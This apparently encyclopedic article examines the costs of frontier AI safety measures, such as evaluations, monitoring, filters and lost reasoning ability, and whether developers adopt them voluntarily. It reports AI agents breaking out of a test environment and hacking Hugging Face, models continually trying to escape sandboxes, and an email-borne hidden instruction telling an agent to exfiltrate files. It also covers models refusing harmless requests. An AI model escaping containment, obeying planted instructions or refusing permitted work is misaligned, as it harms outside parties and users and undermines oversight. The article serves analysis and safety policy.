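# The cost of safety measures in frontier AI, and whether developers adopt them without being required to

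## What safety overheads are and why their uptake is in question

A safety overhead is any extra compute, staff time, lost capability or delay that a developer bears to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer. (Compute is the processing done by specialised chips and, by extension, the money spent on it.) The term applies above all to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and occasionally hold a model back. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management in the industry as largely voluntary, though a small number of jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. It is unclear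 whether all frontier developers will voluntarily adopt the measures with larger overheads, and keep them once they become a burden.

### How a frontier model is made and used

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, or weights, change during training until its outputs fit a set of examples. Staff and contractors first gather these examples, which include text, images and code, largely from the internet, then remove duplicates and unwanted material. A developer that also wants to remove dangerous knowledge pays for the extra sorting and may lose something useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Ngo and colleagues filtered the training documents. The resulting models produced less harmful text but were slightly worse at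 modelling language.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so time on those chips is valuable. Stopping a run to examine a half-trained model, or starting it late because the safeguards aren't ready, is an overhead even if it involves no direct payment.

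Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't dependably do what a user asks. To turn it into an assistant, the developer post-trains it, first by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and trains it to produce ones that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on which of several answers people preferred. For mathematics and code, software can often check the answer directly. Much of the safety training happens during post-training. It requires human raters, further training runs and researchers' time, and it can weaken abilities that the base model had.

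The developer may then use the model internally before releasing it. Safety measures at this stage, such as limits on which computer systems the model can access, slow down the developer's own staff. For public release, the developer builds the model into a product and often adds a classifier, a small model that labels text or activity as acceptable or not, so the product can block what is unacceptable. Release also involves testing, waiting for the results, and monitoring afterwards.

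Some of these costs are fixed, while others rise with use. A developer pays for a round of tests once per model, however many people use the model. A classifier that checks every answer is a per-use cost, so it grows with traffic. Per-use costs probably matter more than they did a few years ago, because developers now get much of their improvement by having models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A monitor that checks this reasoning has to process the extra text.

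### The alignment tax

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI, which roughly means getting it to pursue what people intend, would require extra code and testing and rule out some of the fastest methods. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. "Safety tax" means the same thing.

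*Alignment Tax*, markovial's reference entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the usual definition of an alignment tax as the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned alternative. The word "tax" is a little misleading, since the cost includes developers' time, compute and lost performance as well as money. "Safety overhead" is a somewhat wider term because it also covers misuse filters, monitoring and delay, which don't change the model itself.

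markovial marks out the range with two limiting cases. At one end is No Tax, where the aligned system performs just as well and nobody has a reason to deploy anything else. At the other is Max Tax, where alignment destroys all the performance, so that the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. A legal duty to align would be redundant in a world of No Tax and would amount to a ban in a world of Max Tax. The entry expects reality to fall somewhere between, though No Tax may not be the true lower limit. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) raises the possibility that alignment work could leave a system better off than its unaligned counterpart.

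Early measurements gave that possibility some support. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a simple intervention at Anthropic, a prompt of about 4,600 words containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python coding, the prompt made small models clearly worse and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The researchers warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

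Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more intensive method. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3, the company's large model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. Scores fell on several public tests of question answering and translation, but mixing some of the original pretraining task back into the training recovered most of the loss. By OpenAI's own figures, the final training runs took under 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

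Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, later split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes. Leike suggested putting the performance tax in terms of compute. If the aligned model needs *T* per cent more compute at the time of use to get back to its old score, the tax is *T* per cent. A model that must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer therefore carries a tax of 100 per cent. One that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks carries 30 per cent, since it makes three extra attempts on that tenth. (Leike's own figure is 40, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

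Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies or governments can accept it and keep a system out of use until it is safe. Or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing ones easier to align, until developers accept it without much persuasion. Mandates belong to the first approach and engineering to the second. The two approaches complement each other, because a smaller tax takes less resolve to accept.

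### Who gets the benefit

A developer's willingness to pay for safety depends on who benefits, and car brakes are an example. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Good brakes protect the people in the car, who will pay more for a car that stops. The manufacturer therefore receives part of the benefit, called its private benefit. Good brakes also protect pedestrians, but their safety is an external benefit because they pay the manufacturer nothing for it.

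In a hypothetical example, a safety test costs an AI developer $10 million, saves it $4 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and prevents $20 million of harm to everyone else. The total benefit of $24 million makes the test well worth running, but a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it. If the test saved the developer $12 million instead, the developer would run it without being required to. The dispute about uptake concerns measures that cost more than the developer's own benefit but less than the total benefit.

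A mandate is binding if it creates a legal duty to take a measure or reach a result and sets a penalty for failing to meet that duty. In the example, the test leaves the developer $6 million worse off, so the penalty, after allowing for the chance of escaping it, must exceed $6 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. A company's own safety policy creates no such duty, however detailed it is. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Adoption under such frameworks is voluntary uptake, and a company can rewrite its own framework.

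### The argument that wide uptake needs a mandate

The argument has four premises:

1. Some safety measures impose a cost that rivals can avoid.
2. Much of the benefit of those measures goes to people other than the developer.
3. Competing firms will not carry such a cost for long.
4. The cost will not fall fast enough to remove the problem.

Therefore wide and lasting uptake of those measures needs a binding mandate.

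Unnecessary restrictions may have lost OpenAI some users of its image generator, DALL·E 2. Leike recalls that the company launched it with cautious safeguards that also hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used. He concedes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other respects. But customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch supplier, and he thinks that even a 10 per cent performance tax could lose a company many of them in the long run.

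The people harmed are often not the customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. If the software is biased, it harms the defendants, who did not buy it. The damage from a very large accident could also exceed everything the company owns. Because the company can lose no more than that, it may give such an accident too little weight.

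According to this argument, competition then pushes companies to cut their safety work. Several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second. If one trims its safety work to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others trim too. Once they have all done it, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem because every company would prefer that they all keep up their safety work, but none can bring that about alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who set out this mechanism, offer it as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and, though they do not believe it, that companies care only about profit.

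That safety overheads will fall is a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. Leike reports that post-training took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three by the time he wrote, because the team could reuse code and data. But he expects today's methods to stop working on more capable models, particularly once those models do tasks that people struggle to judge. Each method might therefore take less work over time while the total overhead stays high.

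Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if nothing less than a mandate would work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accept much of the diagnosis but look for ways companies could cooperate. Liability law, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, is another possible alternative to a mandate.

### The view that uptake will come without one

Ordinary theories of product safety, by contrast, predict a good deal of voluntary investment. Buyers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one, and a company that releases something dangerous risks its reputation, lawsuits and heavier regulation. AI has at least one example, InstructGPT. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3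 more than a hundred times larger. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers also chose InstructGPT over GPT-3. This kind of alignment training improved the product, which gives companies a reason to adopt it without being required to.

Costs also fall, and a measure is worth adopting once its benefit to the developer covers its cost. Leike observes that most of the development cost of alignment does not depend on model size, so it takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow. The Anthropic experiments also suggest that overheads shrink with scale, since the prompt that reduced the small models' performance had little or no such effect on the largest ones.

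Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, so few firms build them, and those firms can watch one another and remember who broke a promise. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that cooperation is more likely when developers trust each other, when they share large gains from cooperating and large losses from a general failure to cooperate, and when no single firm can win much by cheating or lose much by being cheated. Being first may also not be worth much. A later entrant can borrow from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh the leader's.

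InstructGPT is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Raters preferred a model that followed instructions, and in most cases it followed them even when the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Leike himself notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own. Demand for helpful models doesn't establish demand for models that refuse customers' requests, and many of the disputed measures involve such refusals. The field may not stay small either. Bengio and colleagues describe cheaper methods, such as training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, that put powerful systems within reach of developers with less money.

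Pharmaceutical companies gain from reaching the market early, but they do not normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think the most plausible reason is that external regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make companies bear more of the cost of a failure. They do not say how much each factor contributes, so supporters of mandates can cite the role of regulation while opponents cite the other factors.

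## What the measures cost in compute, capability and staff

The argument for requiring safety measures starts from the claim that some of them impose costs that rivals can avoid. The larger these costs are, the more this matters. Testing a model before release is mostly a fixed cost, while the cost of filtering and monitoring grows with use. Safety training can make a model less capable. Nearly all safety work also takes chips and engineers that the developer could have used for other work.

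Each cost is a percentage of a different total, so adding the percentages makes little sense. A monitor that needs 20 per cent extra compute may raise a company's total bill by 1 per cent or by 15, depending on how much of the company's work it covers. The evidence is also uneven. University researchers have measured lost capability on open models, whose weights anyone can download, so others can repeat the experiments. The main figures for monitoring and for diverted compute come from OpenAI itself.

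### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer runs evaluations to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Some are automated benchmarks, sets of tasks that software can score. In red-teaming, testers try to misuse the model as an attacker would. Human uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task, such as building a bomb, with the model's help.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of safety evaluations at about $235,000. That would have added 0.12 per cent to the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3 per cent to the estimated $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4. The article is an opinion piece in favour of mandatory testing, and Wilson calls the calculation "back-of-the-napkin math".

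Wilson argues that the cost would be incidental even if the estimate were well off, which is true up to a point. At ten times the estimate, testing would still have added only 1.2 per cent to Gemini's training bill, but at a hundred times it would have added 12 per cent. Wilson also notes that the comparison leaves out staff pay and the cost of running the model for users. Testing would be an even smaller share of a budget that included them.

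The $235,000 covers only the tests. A model that fails one needs more training or new safeguards, then another round of testing, which may delay its release. Under Wilson's own proposal, a company could release a model only if it passed or the company had dealt with the risk, so these extra costs would be hard to avoid.

Wilson also expected testing to become cheaper relative to training. Forecasts had training costs reaching $1 billion by 2027, at which point the same tests would cost about 0.02 per cent as much as training. This assumes that the tests stay the same as models grow, but OpenAI's have changed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company evaluates a model and its safeguards during research, before its own staff use the model for practical work, and again before outsiders get access. Each step requires a safety review. OpenAI has also introduced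 safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Some of this testing is continuous. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to escape from its sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments in which it trains and tests models. A developer that does this pays for testing for as long as it trains models, rather than once before launch, though the cost still doesn't rise with the number of customers.

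Securing the research computers is another large fixed cost. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act by using software tools, broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then tightened the isolation of jobs that run model-written code, put more barriers between risky work and the internet, and removed shared services that an attacker might exploit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount.

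Safety training, by contrast, can take very little compute. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 examples of refusals. On eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, the training took about ten minutes with short examples and about fifteen with long ones, and the longer run used roughly two chip-hours. Frontier developers train larger models on far more data, but the extra training for InstructGPT also took little compute compared with training GPT-3. The larger drawback of safety training is that it can reduce the model's abilities.

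### Filtering and monitoring

Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers their question, but developers also use a lot of it during training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model has to attempt each task before software can score the attempt. A cost that recurs each time a model runs can therefore become large before the model has any customers.

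In the August post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The post mentions no outside check of this estimate.

OpenAI at first required monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model could use tools, and only if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models. On 7 August, the company decided that Astra, a more powerful model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities. It then required monitoring of all Astra inference with tools.

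The 20 per cent overhead is measured against the compute used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. As the Spanish technology site Xataka pointed out, the figure doesn't mean OpenAI devotes a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it was monitoring. The overhead would equal 2 per cent of that total if the monitored inference made up a tenth of it, and 10 per cent if it made up half.

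In August, a spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research that OpenAI would not pass on to customers. That would have been harder to promise by November, when OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools. The monitored work therefore now includes much of what customers pay for, and it grows as they use the models more.

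The August rate may not apply to this larger base. A customer's short question differs greatly from a long training task in which an agent writes and runs code, and OpenAI had already found large differences within its own research. Even so, a much lower rate could cost more in total. Monitoring $4 billion of inference at 6 per cent costs $240 million, compared with $200 million for monitoring $1 billion at 20 per cent.

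Per-use costs are easy to compare with the performance taxes in Leike's scheme, which he measures in extra compute at the time of use. Monitoring every answer at the August rate would be equivalent to a 20 per cent tax. But monitoring can leave the customer's answers unchanged and instead raise the price or reduce the developer's profit, whereas a model that has lost ability gives worse answers.

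### Lost capability

Researchers measure what Leike calls a performance tax by testing a model before and after safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, defines the tax as any fall in the reasoning score, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises.

This definition leaves open whether there is a tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause. That definition assumes the loss is inevitable, but this has to be tested by experiment, and results so far conflict.

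The older experiments, including OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, mostly showed a modest loss of capability that developers could reduce. The survey credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the problem. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained, according to the survey.

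Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, may lose more capability to safety measures than other models do. Huang and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested three open reasoning models that other teams had trained from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The most thoroughly tested, s1.1-32B, averaged 63.4 per cent on three tests of mathematics and science, against 40.8 per cent for the original Qwen model.

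The reasoning training had also made the model much less safe. The researchers put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and had a separate model judge the answers. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of the questions and s1.1-32B to 60.4 per cent. Some of the later safety training was therefore repairing damage from the reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on one of two datasets, each pairing 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In their own set, DirectRefusal, the same short reasoning came before every refusal. The other set came from SafeChain, a dataset by Jiang and colleagues in which the model reasons at length before it refuses. The table shows the results on GPQA, a multiple-choice test that requires PhD-level knowledge.

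| Model | Safety training | GPQA score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek32B | None | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMO32B | None | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 34.8 | 1.2 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

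DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered s1.1-32B's average score across all three tests by 30.9 points to 32.5. That is below the original Qwen model's score, so the safety training more than wiped out the gain from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the same model's average by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

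Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. One of the three tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so the ten-point drop that followed SafeChain training is a difference of three questions. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the drop was 4.2 points, or 21 questions. The DirectRefusal losses are too large to attribute to chance. On MATH500 alone, the score fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent.

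Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when models are trained for one and then the other, but their results suggest that the loss in reasoning is not proportional to the gain in safety. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA, though its harmful answers fell by less than nine points. The researchers suspect that it lost so little because a larger DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain text, which therefore resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. LIMO32B lost eight points from the same training and became no safer.

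Jiang and colleagues reported the opposite result for SafeChain, finding that training on it made models safer and improved their reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues used only a sample of the dataset, made up of plainly harmful questions, which could explain part of the disagreement. The Chinese company DeepSeek also describes the last stage of training for its R1 model as improving helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning, though this is the developer's own account.

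The Georgia Tech experiment probably overstates what a careful developer would lose. Its safety training used only refusals, with no ordinary problems mixed in to preserve the models' existing skills. OpenAI had already shown with InstructGPT that such mixing helps. DirectRefusal may also have taught the models to cut their reasoning short on every kind of question. That explanation is less certain, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability.

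Researchers have since tried to protect reasoning during safety training. One method, RPSA, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* selects training questions of moderate difficulty, rewards answers by criteria that software can verify, and claims to improve safety without reducing general capability. These results, from research groups testing their own methods, make it harder to argue that a large loss is unavoidable, but they don't show how much capability the leading commercial models have lost.

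Standard tests also don't measure one form of lost capability, the refusal of harmless requests. A model could keep a perfect mathematics score while refusing a chemist's legitimate question. One question that *Safety Tax* treats as harmful asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a language student might reasonably want to know. Before safety training, s1.1-32B found the right word after several hundred words of reasoning. After SafeChain training, it still offered vulgar words, but not the correct one. A refusal would have counted as a safety improvement, even though it would have left the student without an answer.

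### Diverted compute and staff

A safety measure that needs no new spending may still take resources from other work. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a September 2026 interview in MIT Technology Review, reports OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that the company had moved between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Chen oversees OpenAI's research teams, so he was in a position to know, but the figure is his own and he gave it while defending the company's record after the Hugging Face hack.

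This shift overlaps with the 20 per cent overhead because both include monitoring, so adding them would count some of the same work twice. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much compute OpenAI might be monitoring. If the whole shift had gone to monitoring at the August rate, it would have covered inference using between 25 and 50 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources. Some of the compute went to other safety work, so the newly monitored share was probably smaller.

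OpenAI had earlier made a larger commitment, pledging 20 per cent of its compute to alignment research, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never fulfilled the pledge. According to Fortune's sources, executives turned down the alignment team's requests for compute, and the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

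A pledge is therefore poor evidence of how much compute safety work uses. The relevant measure is the compute the researchers received, which in this case was evidently less than they had asked for. Chen's figure is better evidence because he was describing a shift that had already happened. OpenAI could reverse that shift, though, as nothing in the interview suggests an outside obligation to maintain it.

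Staff costs are harder to measure than compute costs. *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt*, a September 2026 news item from Austria's news.at, relays a newspaper report that OpenAI took a quarter of its engineers off other projects to close security gaps. The cost depends heavily on how long they were away. Three months would amount to about 6 per cent of a year's engineering time, and a full year to 25 per cent. Salaries alone would understate the loss if no one else at the company could do the postponed work.

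Other developers acknowledge such overheads without quantifying them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap of July 2026 acknowledges that evaluations and monitoring may affect productivity, but Xataka found no figure in it comparable to OpenAI's 20 per cent. OpenAI is the main example here because it has been open about its overheads, and there is no strong reason to think they are typical. It was repairing its systems after a serious failure, and a company that had built in the same protections from the start might have had lower overheads.

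### An example budget

An invented example helps show the relative size of these costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and $4 billion on serving it to users. It spends $10 million on evaluations and filters all the traffic. The filter adds 23.7 per cent to the cost of serving, based on the extra compute Anthropic reported in 2025 for an early version of its filter. The developer also monitors a quarter of the serving at OpenAI's August rate.

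| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Paid once | $10 million |
| Filter | 23.7% of $4,000 million | $948 million |
| Monitoring | 20% of $1,000 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $1,158 million |

The safety overhead comes to 23 per cent of the $5,000 million that the developer would have spent anyway. Evaluations account for less than 1 per cent of the overhead, and per-use costs make up nearly all the rest. If the evaluations cost ten times as much, the overhead would rise only to 25 per cent. If the developer monitored all its serving instead of a quarter of it, the overhead would reach $1,758 million, or 35 per cent.

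An argument based on the price of testing can therefore leave out most of the cost. Wilson may well be right that tests are too cheap to slow a large developer down, but the same developer may still stop paying for a filter on every answer. The $1,158 million also excludes lost capability and diverted staff. To price a seven-point drop in a reasoning score, we would need to know how many customers left because of it, and the value of the engineers' time depends on what they would otherwise have built.

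For a small developer, the proportions can be reversed. Suppose one spends $20 million on training and $20 million on serving, uses the same filter and does no monitoring. If it must also run the $10 million set of evaluations, its overhead is $14.7 million, or 37 per cent of its original budget, and about two-thirds of that is the fixed cost of testing. If adequate tests cost only Wilson's $235,000, the overhead falls to about $5 million, or 12 per cent, almost all of it for the filter.

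## When the developer gains from a safety measure and when only others do

Whether a developer will pay for a safety measure depends on how much of the benefit goes to the developer. Let *c* be the cost of the measure, *p* the benefit to the developer and *e* the benefit to everyone else. A developer that considers only its own finances ignores *e* and adopts the measure if *p* > *c*, but the measure is worth its cost to society as a whole if *p* + *e* > *c*.

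Part of the external benefit may come back to the developer, for example through courts that make it pay for harm. If it gets back a share *s*, it adopts the measure when *p* + *se* > *c*, so *s* must exceed (*c* − *p*)/*e*. In the earlier example, a $10 million test saves the developer $4 million and everyone else $20 million. The developer will run it only if more than 30 per cent of the benefit to others comes back. Suppose victims could recover their full losses but could prove their case only one time in five. Liability would then return about 20 per cent, and the developer would still skip the test. (The condition also leaves out the reactions of rivals, which can raise or lower *p*.)

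### Training that paid for itself

OpenAI gained from training InstructGPT on human feedback. The extra training took little compute, though OpenAI also had to pay for the researchers' time and for about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers even to those of a much larger GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

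In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API after more than a year of trials. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

Outsiders gained less. The models were slightly less toxic and made up fewer facts, but they were not significantly better than GPT-3 at avoiding sexual or violent content. OpenAI also warned that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse. The company relied on other measures to limit misuse, such as content filters and reviews of customers' applications before launch.

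OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its compute to longer-term alignment research, but Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, puts the share it received at 1 to 2 per cent. The research was largely about future systems, so customers had little reason to pay more for it at the time. Rivals can also copy a published safety technique without paying for its development. Arbel, a law professor who favours tax credits and other rewards for safety work, calls this the "appropriability problem".

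### Who gains from the other measures

Business customers have their own reasons to want a reliable model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. In Tsoy's mathematical model, the developer bears no liability and loses no reputation when its AI fails, but it still gains from making the AI safer because it can charge the agencies a higher fee.

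The developer receives only part of the benefit through the fee. Each agency bargains separately with the developer, whose share of the agency's gain depends on the developer's bargaining power, *φ*, which is between 0 and 1. With a subscription fee, this share equals *φ*. With a fee that rises with use, it is smaller, because the fee raises the agencies' running costs and they use the AI less.

Suppose an improvement would cost the developer $20 million and save each of ten agencies $3 million. If *φ* is one half, the developer can expect only $15 million in higher subscription fees, so it won't make the improvement. The agencies would gain $30 million in total and could afford to cover the $5 million shortfall, but they have no way to do so because they bargain separately. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. A developer can therefore spend too little on safety even when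 all the harm falls on paying customers. The result is theoretical, and the model has only one developer, treats all its customers as alike and excludes catastrophic risks.

Resistance to manipulated inputs also matters to these customers. If a customer's AI agent reads incoming email, an attacker can email it a hidden instruction to send out confidential files. The customer is the immediate victim, so it has good reason to pay for a model that ignores such instructions.

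Protection against biological misuse mainly benefits outsiders. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gets nothing from a filter that stops someone else from developing a pathogen, and a biologist may get an unwanted refusal. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This suggests that developers sometimes adopt measures that mainly protect others, though their motives are unclear and may have included both concern for the public and fear of what an attack would do to the company.

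Caution with models that a developer uses only internally also mainly benefits outsiders. The July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, for example, harmed another company, Hugging Face. Customers can hardly reward a developer for being careful with a model they have never seen. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public.

Securing model weights protects both the developer and the public. A thief who copies the weights gets an expensive model without paying to develop it, and can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues say that misuse of openly released weights is harder to prevent and trace because people can copy and modify them outside the developer's control, and the same is true of stolen weights. But while a competitor that sold a service based on stolen weights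 could take a lot of the developer's business, a criminal group might do more harm to the public without taking any customers. The developer's own losses may therefore justify some security, but less than the public needs.

### How the benefit to others can come back

The clearest recent example of a developer changing its conduct after harming an outsider is OpenAI, which tightened its security and widened its monitoring after the Hugging Face hack. These changes came too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face. The hack also threatened OpenAI's reputation, legal position and relations with regulators, so it is hard to say which of these concerns did most to prompt the changes.

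Liability is a less certain route. Bengio and colleagues note that contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, but that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice. Responsibility is also divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application, and the user. Both difficulties lower the developer's chance of paying, and therefore the share *s*. Reputation has a similar weakness, because the public has to connect a company with the harm before blaming it.

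An insurer can make a distant risk affect customers' yearly costs by charging less to those who take precautions. By 1955, at least one car insurer had cut premiums by 10 per cent for drivers who fitted two or more seat belts, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation. To do the same for AI, an insurer would need to estimate how much a safeguard reduces claims. This is difficult because developers can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm.

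Recruitment can also give AI companies a reason to work on safety, because they compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Arbel suggests that companies may come to see a reputation for safety work as a way to attract them. Leike's resignation from OpenAI shows that a company can lose senior staff by neglecting safety. But that risk had evidently not persuaded executives to give his team the compute that, according to Fortune, it had asked for.

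Fear of regulation helped persuade Ford to promote car safety in the 1950s. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, warned colleagues that the government would soon step in if the industry did nothing, and Ronan credits his arguments with winning approval for the plan. In AI, some of the companies that published safety frameworks in 2025 may have been preparing for rules that a few jurisdictions were writing, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. A company can also respond to the threat of regulation by opposing it, and gains less by acting early when the threat is weaker. In April 2026 Arbel described organised resistance from the technology lobby to even light-touch proposals in the United States, and little political support there for mandates.

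### Alignment windfalls

Some writers on AI safety use the term "alignment windfall" for work that helps align AI and also raises the company's profits, usually within a year. The standard example is training on human feedback. Another is a research assistant for people who stake their reputations on its answers, because they are paying for accuracy. These writers argue that companies search hard for profitable ideas and will adopt a windfall once they know about it. Companies may not know, because start-ups rarely plan more than a few months ahead and companies that find a good method tend to keep it secret. Researchers can therefore help by finding windfalls and publicising them, which is easier than persuading a company to accept a loss.

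A developer's financial gain from a safety measure depends on customers, who pay only for safety that they can see and value. They notice when a model ignores their instructions, but other faults are harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so a customer who judged by benchmarks and a pleasant manner could easily have chosen a less safe model.

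Publishing safety scores would not fully solve this. Arbel cites studies in which safety benchmark scores correlated closely with general capability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. Even a perfect score for resistance to biological misuse would matter little to most customers, who do not want to make a weapon and face only a tiny share of the risk themselves. Windfalls are therefore most likely for reliability and usefulness, where market incentives are already fairly strong.

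### Did car safety sell?

Seat belts are a hard case for any simple rule about who benefits. A belt mainly protects the people in the car, so buyers ought to want one, but according to a popular story, Ford promoted safety in 1956 and customers ignored it. In Arbel's retelling, Henry Ford II reportedly complained, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* says that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

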